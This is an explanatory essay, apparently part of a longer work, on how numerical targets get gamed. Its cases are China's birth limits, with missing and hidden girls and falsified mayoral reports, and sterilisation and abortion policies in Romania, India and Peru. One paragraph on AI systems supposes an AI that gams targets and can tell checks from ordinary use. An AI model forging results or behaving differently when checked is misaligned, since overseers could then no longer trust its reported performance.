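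Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical alarm based on death records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if such an alarm had existed and Shipman had known its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

Counting more outcomes makes it harder to neglect any of them. If an eye clinic has a limit on follow-up appointments as well as on first ones, it can't meet one limit by cancelling the other kind of appointment. In the two-task example, an authority that could see both tasks could require at least 2.2 on each. The balanced agent would not need to change, and the neglectful agent's total would rise from 4.00 to 4.47, almost exactly the best possible.

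This works only for measurable outcomes. Bevan and Hood use a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only show where to investigate. Waiting times are dials and hospital death rates are tin openers, while much of clinical quality had no usable data. More measures can also blur priorities. Wales had over 100 health targets in 2003-04, and managers were unsure which ones mattered. Tuscany uses 160 indicators but displays them as points on a dartboard instead of combining them into one grade, so a hospital's overall performance doesn't penalize its good departments or conceal its bad ones.

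Lowering the stakes makes every kind of gaming less worthwhile, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, lower stakes are better where important work is hard to measure. But lowering them also weakens the reason to improve, as Bevan complained about Wales. Tuscany stopped paying its health chief executives by results in 2015, and Bevan reports that this had no effect on performance. The region still ranked them against their peers, however, so it had removed only one of the stakes. An authority can also set a mild penalty for missing the target and a severe one for falsifying the result.

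The most radical remedy is to replace the target with a price. A ministry could charge a hospital for every hour a patient waits, or a factory for every tonne of pollution it emits. No single threshold then separates success from failure, so managers have no reason to aim for results just past it, and even a hospital or factory far from the old target gains from improving. But managers still have a reason to under-report waits and emissions, and to neglect whatever carries no price.

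### Why an authority might still choose a fixed quantity

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) argues that there is no general reason to prefer prices to quantity targets, though economists often do. If an authority knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result by ordering the best quantity or by announcing the price that leads producers to choose it. The two methods differ when the authority is unsure about costs. An error about costs then changes how much people produce if the price is fixed, but if the quantity is fixed, output stays the same and only its cost changes.

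Let B be the benefit of producing some amount of a good, such as clean air, and C the cost. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes as output grows. It is negative, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit changes, and it is positive, because each extra unit costs more. The authority's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit is s², the variance of its error. The average advantage of a price over a quantity is then approximately

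Δ = s²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The price does better than the quantity when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative. Since s² and C″² are positive, the sign of Δ depends only on whether B″ or C″ is larger in absolute value.

If s² = 1, B″ = −3 and C″ = 1, then Δ = 1 × (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1, so setting the quantity works better. To see why, suppose an extra unit costs 1 more than the authority expected.

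| | Change in output | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal response | −0.25 | 0 |
| Fixed quantity | 0 | 0.125 |
| Fixed price | −1 | 1.125 |

Producers who receive a fixed price cut output by one unit, which brings the cost of their last unit back down to the price. But every unit lost makes the next one more valuable to the public, so the ideal cut is only a quarter of a unit. Producers who receive a fixed quantity make no cut, which is a much smaller mistake. If costs turn out 1 lower than expected, the changes in output reverse and the losses are the same. With a flatter benefit curve, such as B″ = −0.5, Δ is 0.25 and the fixed price does better.

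A hard quantity therefore makes most sense where missing it by a little does great damage. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government only offers a price per flight, too few planes may come. Another is a river close to the level of pollution that makes it unfit for swimming. In the human cases, few of the targets are ones where a narrow miss does great damage. For example, a patient who waits four hours and one minute is seldom much worse off than one who waits four hours.

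Another reason to choose a fixed standard is that it can be easier to check. Pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure and so hard to charge for, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Having many producers strengthens the case for prices over quotas, because a price leads those with low costs to do more of the work. In the example above, if the overall cost curve stays the same but three producers share the work and their costs vary independently, a single price does as well as three separate quotas, and with four or more producers it does better. A tradable emissions cap gains some of this advantage, because a factory with high costs can buy permits from one with low costs.

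Weitzman's formula leaves out most of what worries the critics of targets. It assumes that the authority can accurately monitor output under a price and costs under a quantity, so nobody cheats once the plan is in force. It also considers only one variable, so it can't account for harm that moves to something unmeasured. Weitzman also sets aside why the authority should regulate the activity at all, which is fairly clear for pollution but was the main question for births.

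### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about whether the measured gains are real. Barber and Bevan think they largely are. The target's own figures can't settle this, because they would look the same under all four of Bevan and Hood's possibilities. Records that the people under the target don't control, such as death registers or patient surveys, are better evidence.

Even a real gain may not justify the harm that comes with it. Shorter waits for many thousands of people are hard to weigh against blindness in 25. The harm is also less likely to be recorded than the gain, because it falls where nobody was collecting data, so a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that there was none.

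Critics also have to show that the harm would not have occurred anyway. Hospitals without targets also neglect patients, and birth rates have fallen in many countries that never had quotas. Defenders have to show the same for improvements, which may be due more to money or to a trend that had already begun. Both sides need to compare the place that had the target with a similar place that did not, as when England is compared with Wales.

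Supporters of redesign believe it can remove harm, while pessimists expect it to shift the harm elsewhere. In the two-task example, auditing stopped the forgery but led to neglect of the other task. A study that finds less cheating after a reform therefore does not show that total harm fell, unless it also examined work the reform did not cover.

AI systems may also not respond to targets as people do. Barber relies on professional ethics, and Bevan relies on the fear of a bad headline or a lost job. An AI system has no career to protect, and whether it has anything like a professional conscience depends on how its developers trained it. Unpredictable checks will work on it only if it can't tell a check from ordinary use. But developers can give the same system the same task many times, with and without a target, which a health ministry can't do with a hospital.

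## How much harm did China's birth limits cause, and how much was hidden?

After China began enforcing its birth limits, its censuses showed millions fewer girls than expected. Some of these girls had never been born or had died in infancy. Others were alive, but their families and local officials had kept them out of the records. Researchers agree that both happened, but disagree about how many girls were really missing and how much of the loss the limits caused.

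### Fines for parents and targets for officials

For parents, the one-child policy worked largely as a system of prices. According to García's *Pricing Children, Curbing Daughters* (2022), a permit was free for a first child, cost money for a second or third, and was generally unavailable for a fourth. A woman had to register her pregnancy before the fourth month and, to keep a second or third child, sign a contract setting out the payments. García puts the average price at 13,900 dollars in 2020 purchasing power. A child born without a permit got no hukou, the household registration that gives access to schools and health care.

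*The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) reports that an extra child could cost a family 10% to 25% of its annual income for 7 to 14 years, or 0.7 to 3.5 years' income in total. Officials also forced women to have abortions. The share of women of reproductive age who had been sterilised rose from 21% in 1979 to 35% in 1999, though some women chose it. Officials used surgery to meet the target of fewer births, so this harm was not displacement.

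A campaign of forced sterilisation and abortion in 1983 caused unrest, and the next year the government began to relax the rules in some places. *The 'Missing Girls' of China and the Unintended Consequences* (Ebenstein, 2008) reports that the one-child limit came to cover about 35% of the population, mainly in cities. Another 54% lived under a rural "1.5-child" rule, which often allowed a second child if the first was a girl. The rest could have two or three. Ethnic minorities and people in dangerous jobs also had exemptions.

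The limits were targets for officials. Central planners set a birth rate for each province every five years, and the provinces divided the task among their prefectures, which passed it further down. Edin found that township leaders who failed could lose credit for everything else they had achieved. Suárez Serrato and colleagues cite similar evidence that mayors who controlled births poorly were less likely to be promoted, however well they did at other tasks. The birth-planning commissions grew from fewer than 5,000 employees in 1970 to about 400,000 in 1995.

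China's government replaced the one-child rule with a two-child limit in 2016 and announced a three-child limit in 2021. Central and local authorities now want more births. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* lists measures ranging from "baby bonuses" to efforts to reduce abortions without a medical reason.

### What higher fines did

Without interference, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. A 2010 study by Ebenstein matched mothers to their children in samples from three censuses and compared the number of girls with the number expected from this ratio. About 9.3 million girls aged 18 or under were missing in 2000, up from 3.4 million in 1990. Most of the gap was among second children with an older sister. By 2000, 62% of these children were boys, although the ratio among first children was still close to normal.

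To test whether the limits were responsible, Ebenstein used the fact that provinces set their own fines and changed them at different times. Liaoning, for example, raised its fine from one year's income to five in 1992. Prefectures with high fines in 2000 had an unusual share of boys in 1996–2000 but not in 1975–79, before the policy. This suggests that the link between fines and the share of boys didn't arise just because provinces where people most wanted sons also happened to set high fines.

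Ebenstein then looked at mothers aged 35 to 40 who had only daughters when they decided whether to have another child. Doubling the fine made them about 10 percentage points less likely to have a second child and about 10 points less likely to have a third. If they did have another child, it was more likely to be a boy, by 0.8 points for a second child and 2.3 points for a third.

A higher share of boys does not always mean that more girls are missing. Suppose 100 couples each have one daughter, and 20 of them will make sure that their next child is a boy. If all 100 have another child, and half of the other 80 children are boys, there will be 60 boys and 40 girls. If a higher fine leads half of the 80 couples who do not select to stop at one child, the remaining 60 couples will have 40 boys and 20 girls, and the share of boys will rise from 60% to 67%. But 10 girls are missing in both cases,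 because the same 20 couples selected sons and half of them would otherwise have had girls.

Ebenstein recognises this effect but thinks a second one was also at work. A couple who can afford only one more child, and must have a son, will select for sex at the second birth instead of waiting for a third or fourth. This does add to the number of missing girls. The estimates combine the two effects, so they are better evidence that fines changed family decisions than of how many girls are missing because of them.

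The 1.5-child rule was meant to make the policy more tolerable, but it probably made the sex imbalance worse. It discouraged further births in families that already had a son, while allowing them in families that were still trying for one. The discouraged births might have reduced the imbalance, because some Chinese parents with two sons select for a daughter. In 2000, 61% of third children born to parents with two sons were girls.

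García instead followed the same women as the price they faced changed with their age, province and the exemptions they qualified for. A 1% increase in the price reduced the chance of a birth by 0.7%. García calculates that the policy lowered fertility by 0.3 children per woman, from about 2.7 to 2.4, and that all the reduction was in girls. The policy also raised the number of boys per 100 girls from 109.3 to 110.4.

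These last two results are inconsistent. At 109.3 boys per 100 girls, 2.7 children are about 1.4 boys and 1.3 girls. Taking away 0.3 girls would leave more than 140 boys per 100 girls, far above the 110.4 that García reports. The reported ratios imply that about half of the prevented births were boys. García says the calculation of these totals is stylised and needs strong assumptions. The finding that mothers whose first child was a girl reacted most to the price does not depend on this calculation.

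Both studies also share a gap. They measure fines, and nobody has comparable records of where and when officials used force.

### Land reform, ultrasound and the campaign of the 1970s

The ratio of boys to girls began to rise around 1980, when fines in the countryside were still mild. Until 1984 rural couples could generally have a second child without penalty. Almond, Li and Zhang (2013), in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China*, argue that the break-up of collective farming between 1978 and 1984 was an important cause. Households received their own plots and could keep what they earned after meeting their obligations to the state, so many of them soon had more money.

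Land reform and the one-child policy began at about the same time, so national figures can't separate their effects. Almond and colleagues collected the starting dates of both from the official histories of 914 counties. Land reform came first in 27% of the counties and the birth policy in 48%, and the two coincided in the rest. The dates were almost uncorrelated. Among second children with an older sister, the sex ratio rose from 1.1 boys per girl to 1.3 within four years of land reform, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for the timing of the birth policy. They attribute about half of the rise in the rural sex ratio between 1978 and 1986, or about one million missing girls, to land reform.

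The most likely reason is income. The effect was larger among better-educated parents and in counties where harvests grew most, but it was no larger where male labour was especially valuable. Some parents could now afford to travel to a provincial capital for an ultrasound scan. Only 4% of rural counties had an ultrasound machine in the early 1980s, but the sex ratio rose more in counties with a railway to a provincial capital that had one.

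This is good evidence that the limits were not the only cause, but it does not contradict Ebenstein's main result. Most of the increase that Ebenstein measured came between the 1990 and 2000 censuses, well after land reform ended. The birth policy may also have mattered early on, since rural couples faced a penalty for a third child, which made the second their last chance to have a son without a penalty.

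Ultrasound gave parents a means of sex selection rather than a reason for it. The economists Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li and Lingsheng Meng compared counties that acquired machines at different times, and attributed 40% to 50% of the imbalance to local access. This share can't be subtracted from the share due to the limits, because the same missing girl can count fully towards both. If a couple would have aborted a girl only because they faced a fine and had access to a scan, removing either would have prevented the abortion. By the 1990s scans were available in most of the country, so differences between strict and lenient areas in that decade are more likely to come from the rules. Mothers with one daughter were 3 percentage points more likely to have a son next if they lived under the one-child limit.

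Girls were going missing in the 1970s, before the one-child policy, when the government campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Study finds China's population control policy before the One Child Policy* summarises research by Kimberly Babiarz, Grant Miller and colleagues, who attribute about 210,000 missing girls to this campaign. Very few parents could learn the sex of a fetus then, so the researchers conclude that these girls died after birth, from neglect or infanticide. Among children born to couples who already had several children but no son, there were 117 boys for every 100 girls.

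This finding weakens the case against the one-child rule in particular, but it strengthens the case against birth limits in general, because pressure to have fewer children led to girls' deaths even under a less strict limit and without ultrasound.

### Girls who reappeared in later censuses

In 1996 a farmer in northern Shaanxi introduced three children to visiting researchers and, with a wink, called the middle one the "non-existent one". The family had registered their first daughter but not their second, and when a boy was born, they registered him as the second child.

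Later censuses can reveal such children. Without immigration, the number of living people born in a given year can only fall as people die. If a later census counts more of them, either the earlier one missed people or the later one counted some people twice.

The group born in 1982 was 2.6 million larger at age 18 than census-takers had first recorded. But the additional children included 107 boys for every 100 girls, so counting them barely reduced the shortage of girls. By contrast, the recorded size of the group born in 1990 had grown by 2.9 million women and 1.9 million men by 2010, and its ratio had fallen from 112 males per 100 females to 103. About 1.8 million girls would normally be born alongside 1.9 million boys, so only the other 1.1 million women reduce the shortage.

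Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy used comparisons like these in 2016 to argue that most of the missing girls were alive. Andrea den Boer and Valerie Hudson explain and criticise their method in New Security Beat's *Have China's Missing Girls Actually Been There All Along?* Shi and Kennedy found at least 550,000 more hidden women than hidden men in each year of birth they examined. They multiplied this by 20 years to get 11 million, and concluded that hidden girls made up 73% of those missing from the births of 1990 to 2010. The multiplication is weak because the people they had compared were at least 20 years old in 2010, but they applied the result to people who were mostly younger. About half of these younger people were born after the 2000 census, so no second census had yet counted them.

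Earlier work had found a much lower share. *China's Missing Girls* (Cai and Lavely, 2003) found 12.8 million girls missing from the births of 1980 to 2000. Fewer than a third of the young girls missing from the 1990 census had been counted by 2000.

In 2017 Yong Cai, who had helped produce that estimate, objected that census, school and survey figures all still showed a real shortage of girls. Families who hid a young daughter would have to register her by secondary school, so the sex ratio should improve among older pupils. The school figures are an imperfect check, because until 2010 they left out many children of migrant workers, and they may also have missed unregistered girls. In *Missing Girls, Indirect Measures and Critical Assumptions* (2017), Shi and Kennedy conceded that their own estimate was too high and put the number of hidden girls nearer to 10 million than 15 million, with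 a margin of error in the millions. According to Maags's review of their 2019 book, they later held that 10 million girls were hidden and another 10 million were truly missing.

A later comparison in the same journal, the *China Quarterly*, covers everyone born in the 1980s and 1990s. More than half of the nearly 15 million girls missing in 2000 appear in the 2010 figures.

| Decade of birth | Girls missing in the 2000 census | Still missing in the 2010 census | Share that reappeared |
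|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 4.55 million | 0.2 million | 96% |
| 1990s | 10.4 million | 6.3 million | 39% |

One possible reason is that people had less to fear in 2010. The authorities promised not to give census information to the birth-control offices to set fines, and not to judge local governments by it. If that is right, separating the census from penalties made it more accurate.

Den Boer and Hudson doubt the 2010 figures for people in their twenties, who were born in the 1980s. Many had moved for work, and the census registered migrants both where they lived and where they came from, so it may have counted some of them twice. Between 2000 and 2010, the recorded number of women in this group also rose by 3.4 million, while the number of men fell by 3.4 million, far more than could have died. Double counting could explain the additional women but not the missing men, so there may have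 been another error. However, a large sample survey in 2015 found similar sex ratios, which makes an error specific to the 2010 census less likely.

The two sides are closer on the 1990s than they seem. Den Boer and Hudson used the number of teenagers in the 2010 census to estimate how many girls under ten the 2000 census had missed. They concluded that under-reporting explained 41% of the shortage (22% to 63%, depending on the ages used), which is close to the 39% in the table. So roughly two-fifths of the girls missing from the 1990s were probably hidden, and five or six million were really missing. The two sides disagree mainly about the 1980s, when the real shortage could have been close to zero or several million.

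Estimates of missing girls vary partly because researchers assume different normal sex ratios. The 2000 census counted 86 million boys and 73 million girls under ten. A normal ratio of 102.5 boys per 100 girls implies that 10.7 million girls were missing, while Ebenstein's ratio of 105.9 implies 8.0 million. That is a difference of 2.7 million for a single decade, before accounting for any girls who were hidden.

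Hidden girls also complicate Ebenstein's findings. A higher fine gives parents a stronger reason to hide a daughter as well as to abort one, and in a census the two look the same. Ebenstein found that, among children with two older sisters, boys were born on average a third of a year later than girls, and took this as a sign that some mothers had first aborted a girl. But having a girl and never registering her would produce the same delay. The delay is strong evidence that parents intervened, and against the theory that hepatitis caused the imbalance, but it doesn't show whether they aborted girls or hid them.

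Hidden girls were alive, but many had little access to health care or to school beyond the primary years because they lacked a hukou. This harm did not appear in the birth figures either.

### Mayors and the figures they reported

Village and township leaders faced penalties for unauthorised births, so they had their own reasons not to report them, even though a child is hard to hide from officials in a small village.

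Suárez Serrato and colleagues studied how the birth limits affected mayors' careers. Local workers kept a card on each woman of reproductive age and recorded her births. The prefecture added up the results and sent a single figure to the province, which decided on the mayor's promotion. The mayor therefore had a reason and an opportunity to change the figure. National surveys in 1988, 1992 and 1997 served as audits, and the 1992 survey found that reported birth rates were 18% too low.

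The researchers compared promotions with the population growth that each mayor reported, relative to the target, and with a measure of the mayor's success that they reconstructed from later census records, which the mayor could not alter. Reporting one fewer person of growth per 1,000 inhabitants raised the chance of promotion by 13%, about as much as a 10% increase in the local economy. The census measure did not predict promotion. Provinces were trying to promote mayors who were good at controlling births, but according to the researchers, the provinces were in effect choosing at random.

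The word "random" may be a little strong. Families hid children from the census too, which introduced errors into the reconstructed measure that make a real relationship harder to detect. Still, the contrast with the reported figures is large, and mayors falsified less when an audit was more likely. That is hard to explain if the discrepancies were only clerical mistakes.

In the researchers' model, an audit always exposes a large lie but only sometimes a small one. The least able mayors would need a large lie to compete, so they tell the truth and lose. More able mayors can win with a small lie. Honest figures therefore become a sign of low ability, but provincial officials who take the figures literally cannot tell.

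The false records need to be judged separately from the harm to girls. Officials falsified birth rates to protect their careers, while families aborted, neglected or hid daughters because they wanted a son and faced a limit. A false birth rate did not itself injure anyone, and in some cases it probably prevented an injury, because an official who left a birth out of the report did not have to prevent it by force. In the two-task example earlier, an agent that forged its result did less damage than one that honestly met an excessive target, and something similar may have happened in Chinese villages. Suárez Serrato and colleagues found that mayors worked harder at birth control when audits were stricter, so better auditing would have put more pressure on women as well as making the figures more accurate.

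But the false figures did do harm. The researchers think they helped keep the policy in place for so long, because the government believed that the mayors who reported success were its best.

### False twins, abandoned girls and stolen boys

Twins gave couples a legal way to have two children. The reported rate of twin births more than doubled between the late 1960s and the early 2000s, from 3.5 to 7.5 per thousand births. *One-Child Policy and the Rise of Man-Made Twins* (Huang, Lei and Zhao, 2014) attributes more than a third of the increase to the policy. Some women took fertility drugs to conceive twins, and other parents registered two children of different ages as twins. In 2000 an investigation in Yunnan province found 700 false pairs in 342 villages. Of 23 pairs reported as born in 1999, 18 were false.

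Huang and colleagues looked for signs of such false pairs in national data. Real twins are the same age, so they should differ less in height than ordinary siblings. Reported twins differed more in height where fines were higher. The twin rate also rose from 3.9 to 6.7 per thousand among the Han majority, but only from 3.8 to 4.5 among ethnic minorities, who faced looser limits. The comparison with minorities is important because twin rates rose elsewhere too, including in the United States, where the rate went from 18.9 to 33.3 per thousand between 1980 and 2009. The scale was small, since a third of the Chinese increase is little more than one birth in a thousand. The children in these false pairs were at least registered, though one of each pair had the wrong birthday.

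Abandonment and abduction did far more harm to each child. *Where Have All the Children Gone?* (Bao, Galiani and colleagues, 2019) used data from a website where Chinese families search for missing relatives. By June 2018 the site held 16,969 family reports of abandoned children and 24,175 of abducted ones. The researchers compared reports from 1988 to 2001 with the fines in each area.

When the local fine for exceeding the birth limit rose by the equivalent of a year's income, reported abandonments rose by 14%. The effect was clear only for girls, and mainly for newborns. A couple who gave up a daughter before the neighbours knew of her could try again for a son within the limit.

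When the average fine in neighbouring areas rose by a year's income, reported abductions in a prefecture rose by 35.7%, though the effect was clear only for boys. Families who wanted a son but could not risk the fine for another daughter could buy a boy from traffickers, who mostly took boys aged one to four from places 300 to 600 kilometres away. An official who raised the fine could therefore see fewer births locally while boys were abducted from families in other prefectures.

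These figures include only families who reported a case, often decades later, so they can't show the total number. They are more useful for showing how reports changed with the fines. Bao and colleagues no longer found either effect after 2002, when officials enforced the rules less strictly and collected fewer of the fines. That supports their explanation, since a fine that nobody expects to pay should not change what parents do.

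### How much of the fall in births was due to the limits?

The government wanted a smaller population, and officials have claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from a 1990s analysis in which government researchers extended the birth-rate trend from 1950–1970 out to 1998. This gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people, compared with an actual 15.6, and they credited the difference to birth planning. But birth rates also fell quickly in neighbouring countries as they grew richer, so a trend that ends in 1970 is a poor guide to what would have happened in China without the policy.

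Whyte, Feng and Cai (2015) point out that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began. They attribute most of the rest to economic development. After 1979 the rate stayed at about 2.5 children per woman until 1987, even though the new policy was supposed to reduce it.

The official figure still has some support. Projections based on other countries' experience suggest that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015 without any birth programmes. The lower number comes from a comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme. These projections cover the 1970s campaign as well as the one-child policy, and they depend heavily on which countries the researcher thinks China would have resembled.

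Estimates from within China are lower. Babiarz, Miller and colleagues calculate that the campaign of the 1970s reduced fertility by 0.9 births per woman, 28% of the decline in that period. García estimates that the one-child policy reduced it by 0.3. The methods differ, so the results can only be added roughly, but the total is 1.2 births per woman, three-quarters of it due to the earlier campaign. By these estimates, the one-child policy prevented some births, but far fewer than the official claim implies.

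Birth numbers after the one-child rule ended are further evidence that, by then, the limit was preventing relatively few births. *The Effect of Family Fertility Support Policies on Fertility* reports that 1.31 million more children were born in 2016 than in 2015. Annual births then fell every year, and by 2021 they were over 7 million below the 2016 level. In a 2017 survey, 77.4% of women of childbearing age did not plan to have more children because of the cost. This is weaker evidence about the 1980s, when many rural families wanted several children. Decades of one-child families may also have changed how many children people wanted.

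## Did the harm end with the quota? Romania, India and Peru

China has replaced its birth limits, but too recently for anyone to know which effects will last. Romania, India and Peru ended their harshest population policies decades ago, so researchers have had time to study the later effects. Romania banned abortion to increase births. India and Peru gave health workers and other officials sterilisation quotas to reduce them.

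### Romania's abortion ban

Romania had 19 million people in 1966, and its communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted many more. He later set a goal of 30 million by 2000. Abortion had been legal on request since 1957 and was the main method of birth control, with about four abortions for every birth. In October 1966 Decree 770 banned abortion for most women. The exceptions included women over 45, women with four children, and pregnancies that endangered the woman's life. Modern contraceptives were very hard to get.

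Romania's abortion ban took effect before most couples could adapt. Pop-Eleches (2006), in *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children*, reports that births doubled in 1967, as the fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman. The rate then fell as people turned to withdrawal, smuggled contraceptives and illegal abortions, and by the early 1980s it was close to two. The government responded with stricter enforcement, but fertility rose only slightly. Doctors examined women for pregnancy at their workplaces, police watched hospitals for signs of illegal abortion, and by some accounts doctors lost pay if their district had too few births.

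Unsafe abortions killed about 10,000 women while the ban was in force. In 1989 Romania had about 170 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, roughly twice the rate in 1966, and abortion caused 87% of them. A new government repealed the ban on 26 December 1989, the day after Ceaușescu's execution, and the maternal death rate halved in 1990. Most of the deaths from abortion therefore stopped soon after the ban ended. Couples were slower to change their methods of birth control. Abortion was now legal, and in 1990 there were still about three abortions for every birth, partly because few people had experience with modern contraceptives.

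Repeal came too late to help the children born because of the ban. Pop-Eleches compared people born in 1967 shortly before the number of births jumped with those born shortly after. After adjusting for family background, Pop-Eleches found that the second group did worse at school and at work. Without that adjustment, the second group had more schooling and better jobs as adults, because urban and educated women had been the most likely to have abortions before the ban, and their share of births rose when abortion became illegal.

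An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that before a ban, 30% of babies have educated mothers. Of these children, 80% finish secondary school, compared with 40% of the others, so the overall rate is 52%. After the ban, 45% of babies have educated mothers, but the rates in the two groups fall to 78% and 38%. The overall rate rises to 56%, even though children in both groups do worse.

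The adjusted comparison better shows how the ban affected a child from a given kind of family, but it adjusts only for characteristics that the census recorded, and the mothers may have differed in other ways. Later censuses suggest that the effects reached another generation. People whose mothers were affected by the ban wanted fewer children, and the social position they inherited explains only about a third of the difference. The ban was meant to increase the population but may have slightly reduced it in the long run.

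*The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Child Health Outcomes and Abandonment* examines the end of Romania's abortion ban. Legalisation had little measurable effect on children's health at birth or their growth at ages four and five, but parents seem to have abandoned fewer children.

### India's Emergency

Indira Gandhi's government ruled India under a state of emergency from June 1975 to March 1977, and imprisoned many of its opponents. Her son Sanjay Gandhi, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. The central government gave each state a sterilisation target, and some states set themselves much higher ones. The states divided their targets among districts, where officials passed them on to non-medical staff.

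Teachers, police officers and clerks each had to bring in a quota of people to be sterilised. In Uttar Pradesh, the state's most senior civil servant warned that staff who missed their monthly targets would lose their salaries and could face suspension. A clerk could not refuse such an order but could usually find somebody poorer to pressure. In the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, police rounded up hundreds of men and took many of them to be sterilised.

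The anthropologist Emma Tarlo later studied a part of Delhi where the government had resettled people from demolished slums. Many families there had needed a sterilisation certificate to get a plot of land, and low-paid government workers had needed one to keep their jobs. People with a little money could get the credit by paying someone else to have the operation, so the pressure ultimately fell on those who most needed the money.

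Surgeons in India carried out about 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, when the central government's target was 4.3 million. About three-quarters of the patients in the second year were men. An official inquiry later gathered reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 sterilisations of unmarried people. The government lost the election of March 1977, partly because of anger over sterilisation, and the number of operations fell below one million the next year.

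### What happened when India dropped its national targets

Sterilisation targets returned within a few years, but health workers now recruited mainly women. Men's anger had helped to bring down a government, and few politicians wanted to risk provoking it again.

In April 1996 India's central government abolished its targets for each method of contraception. Local health workers were supposed to plan from what people in their area wanted. In principle, abolishing a harmful target is the simplest remedy, since nobody can then be punished for missing it. Sterilisations fell from about 4.4 million to 3.9 million in the first year, but recovered within a few years. The recovery is hard to interpret, because many women wanted the operation, often for lack of a good alternative.

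The instructions health workers received are better evidence. Many states kept setting numbers, which they now called "expected levels of achievement". In 2012 Human Rights Watch reported that health workers in Gujarat were threatened with pay cuts or dismissal if they did not find enough women for sterilization.

In November 2014 a surgeon in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh sterilised 83 women in a few hours at a temporary camp in a disused hospital. Government guidelines allowed 30 operations a day. Thirteen of the women died. Investigators disagreed about whether infection or contaminated medicine killed them, so nobody can attribute the deaths to a quota with certainty. But the organisers probably would not have scheduled 83 operations for one surgeon if the total had not mattered.

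India's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 on a case that had begun with a similar camp in Bihar. It noted that 363 people had died after sterilisation between 2010 and 2013. It told the authorities to end the camps within three years and states not to set targets that would lead health workers to force people into the operation. But in February 2020, health officials in Madhya Pradesh ordered male health workers to bring in at least one man for sterilisation or face loss of pay and compulsory retirement. They withdrew the order within days, after a public outcry.

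The quotas probably survived partly because the 1996 reform removed the national target but kept the measure and many of the local rewards. Clinics still reported how many operations they had performed, and the government still paid staff for each one. A manager who could compare these totals could easily turn them back into targets.

### Peru's monthly quotas

In 1996 the Peruvian government of Alberto Fujimori, an elected president who had taken control of much of the press and the courts, began a family planning programme as part of its campaign against poverty. One published goal was for every woman who gave birth or had an abortion in a health facility to receive individual counselling and leave with a safe contraceptive method. *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (Leon-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2022) reports that the government also set very ambitious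 monthly sterilisation targets for each region. Senior officials had to report progress directly to the president.

Peru's health ministry told the ombudsman that its figures were only for planning, and denied setting quotas for clinics or individual staff, or penalties for missing them. Yet in an undated notice, the ministry told health workers in the Andean region of Huancavelica to each bring in two or three sterilisation patients a month, and promised prizes to the best clinics. In October 1997 a memo in the northern region of Piura told an employee to find two patients that month or lose their contract. The ministry may have meant its figures as forecasts, but in Piura they had become a hard target.

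In June 1997 Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three who lived in Piura, went to her local clinic for dental treatment. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have her tubes tied. She signed a form on 1 July, and two days later staff operated on her and 14 other women in a clinic that was not equipped for an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died after 19 days in intensive care. Less than three months after her death, officials sent the memo demanding two patients.

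An inquiry by Peru's congress found that 314,605 women and 24,563 men were sterilised. The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru*, gives a lower figure for women, just over 272,000. Nobody knows how many of these people were forced. The organisation, which represents victims, counts almost 7,000 forced sterilisations and says that consent records were missing or incomplete for 59% of the operations. That percentage is a poor guide to how many were forced, because a woman may have agreed without completing a form, and Ramos signed one under pressure.

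In January 1998 the ombudsman recommended that the ministry stop setting targets for the number of patients recruited and instead count how many people had received information about every method. In March the ministry changed its goal for maternity patients from starting contraception to receiving counselling. It also required two counselling sessions and a 72-hour wait before a sterilisation, but it had not yet changed its targets for the use of each method. Sterilisations of women fell from about 110,000 in 1997 to 26,000 in 1998, but in 1999 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights heard that mass sterilisations were continuing and that many of them were forced.

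### Coercion with and without a number

Some of the harm in these countries did not depend on a numerical target. Romania's abortion ban would have led to unsafe abortions even if Ceaușescu had never announced a population goal. Forced sterilisation is a grave injury whether the official responsible is trying to meet a quota or believes that poor people have too many children.

A quota adds to a policy's harm when it leads officials to do things that don't serve even the policy's own aim. Sterilising a man who is too old to have more children does nothing to reduce births, but it counts towards a quota like any other operation. A quota can also draw in people who would otherwise have taken no part, such as schoolteachers whose salaries depend on finding sterilisation patients. Since a quota counts only completed operations, it gives clinics no reason to spend time on counselling or aftercare.

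It is much harder to say how much coercion would have remained if governments had pursued the same policies without quotas. The three times India and Peru changed policy provide a rough comparison.

| Change | Sterilisations in the year before | Sterilisations in the year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1977: the Emergency ends and the government loses power | 8.1 million | 0.95 million | 88% |
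| India, 1996: the central government drops its targets | 4.4 million | 3.9 million | 11% |
| Peru, 1998: reports of abuse and new consent rules | 110,000 (women only) | 26,000 (women only) | 76% |

The smallest fall followed India's 1996 reform, which mainly removed a numerical target. In India in 1977 and Peru in 1998, officials had a new reason to avoid force as well as less reason to meet a target. Indian voters had just punished a government for coercion, and Peru's ombudsman and some newspapers had exposed abuses. The comparison is not exact, because India's programme was much less violent in 1996 than in 1976 and so had less coercion to remove. But it fits the evidence that local managers kept their own quotas after the national ones had gone.

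### The loss of trust in health services

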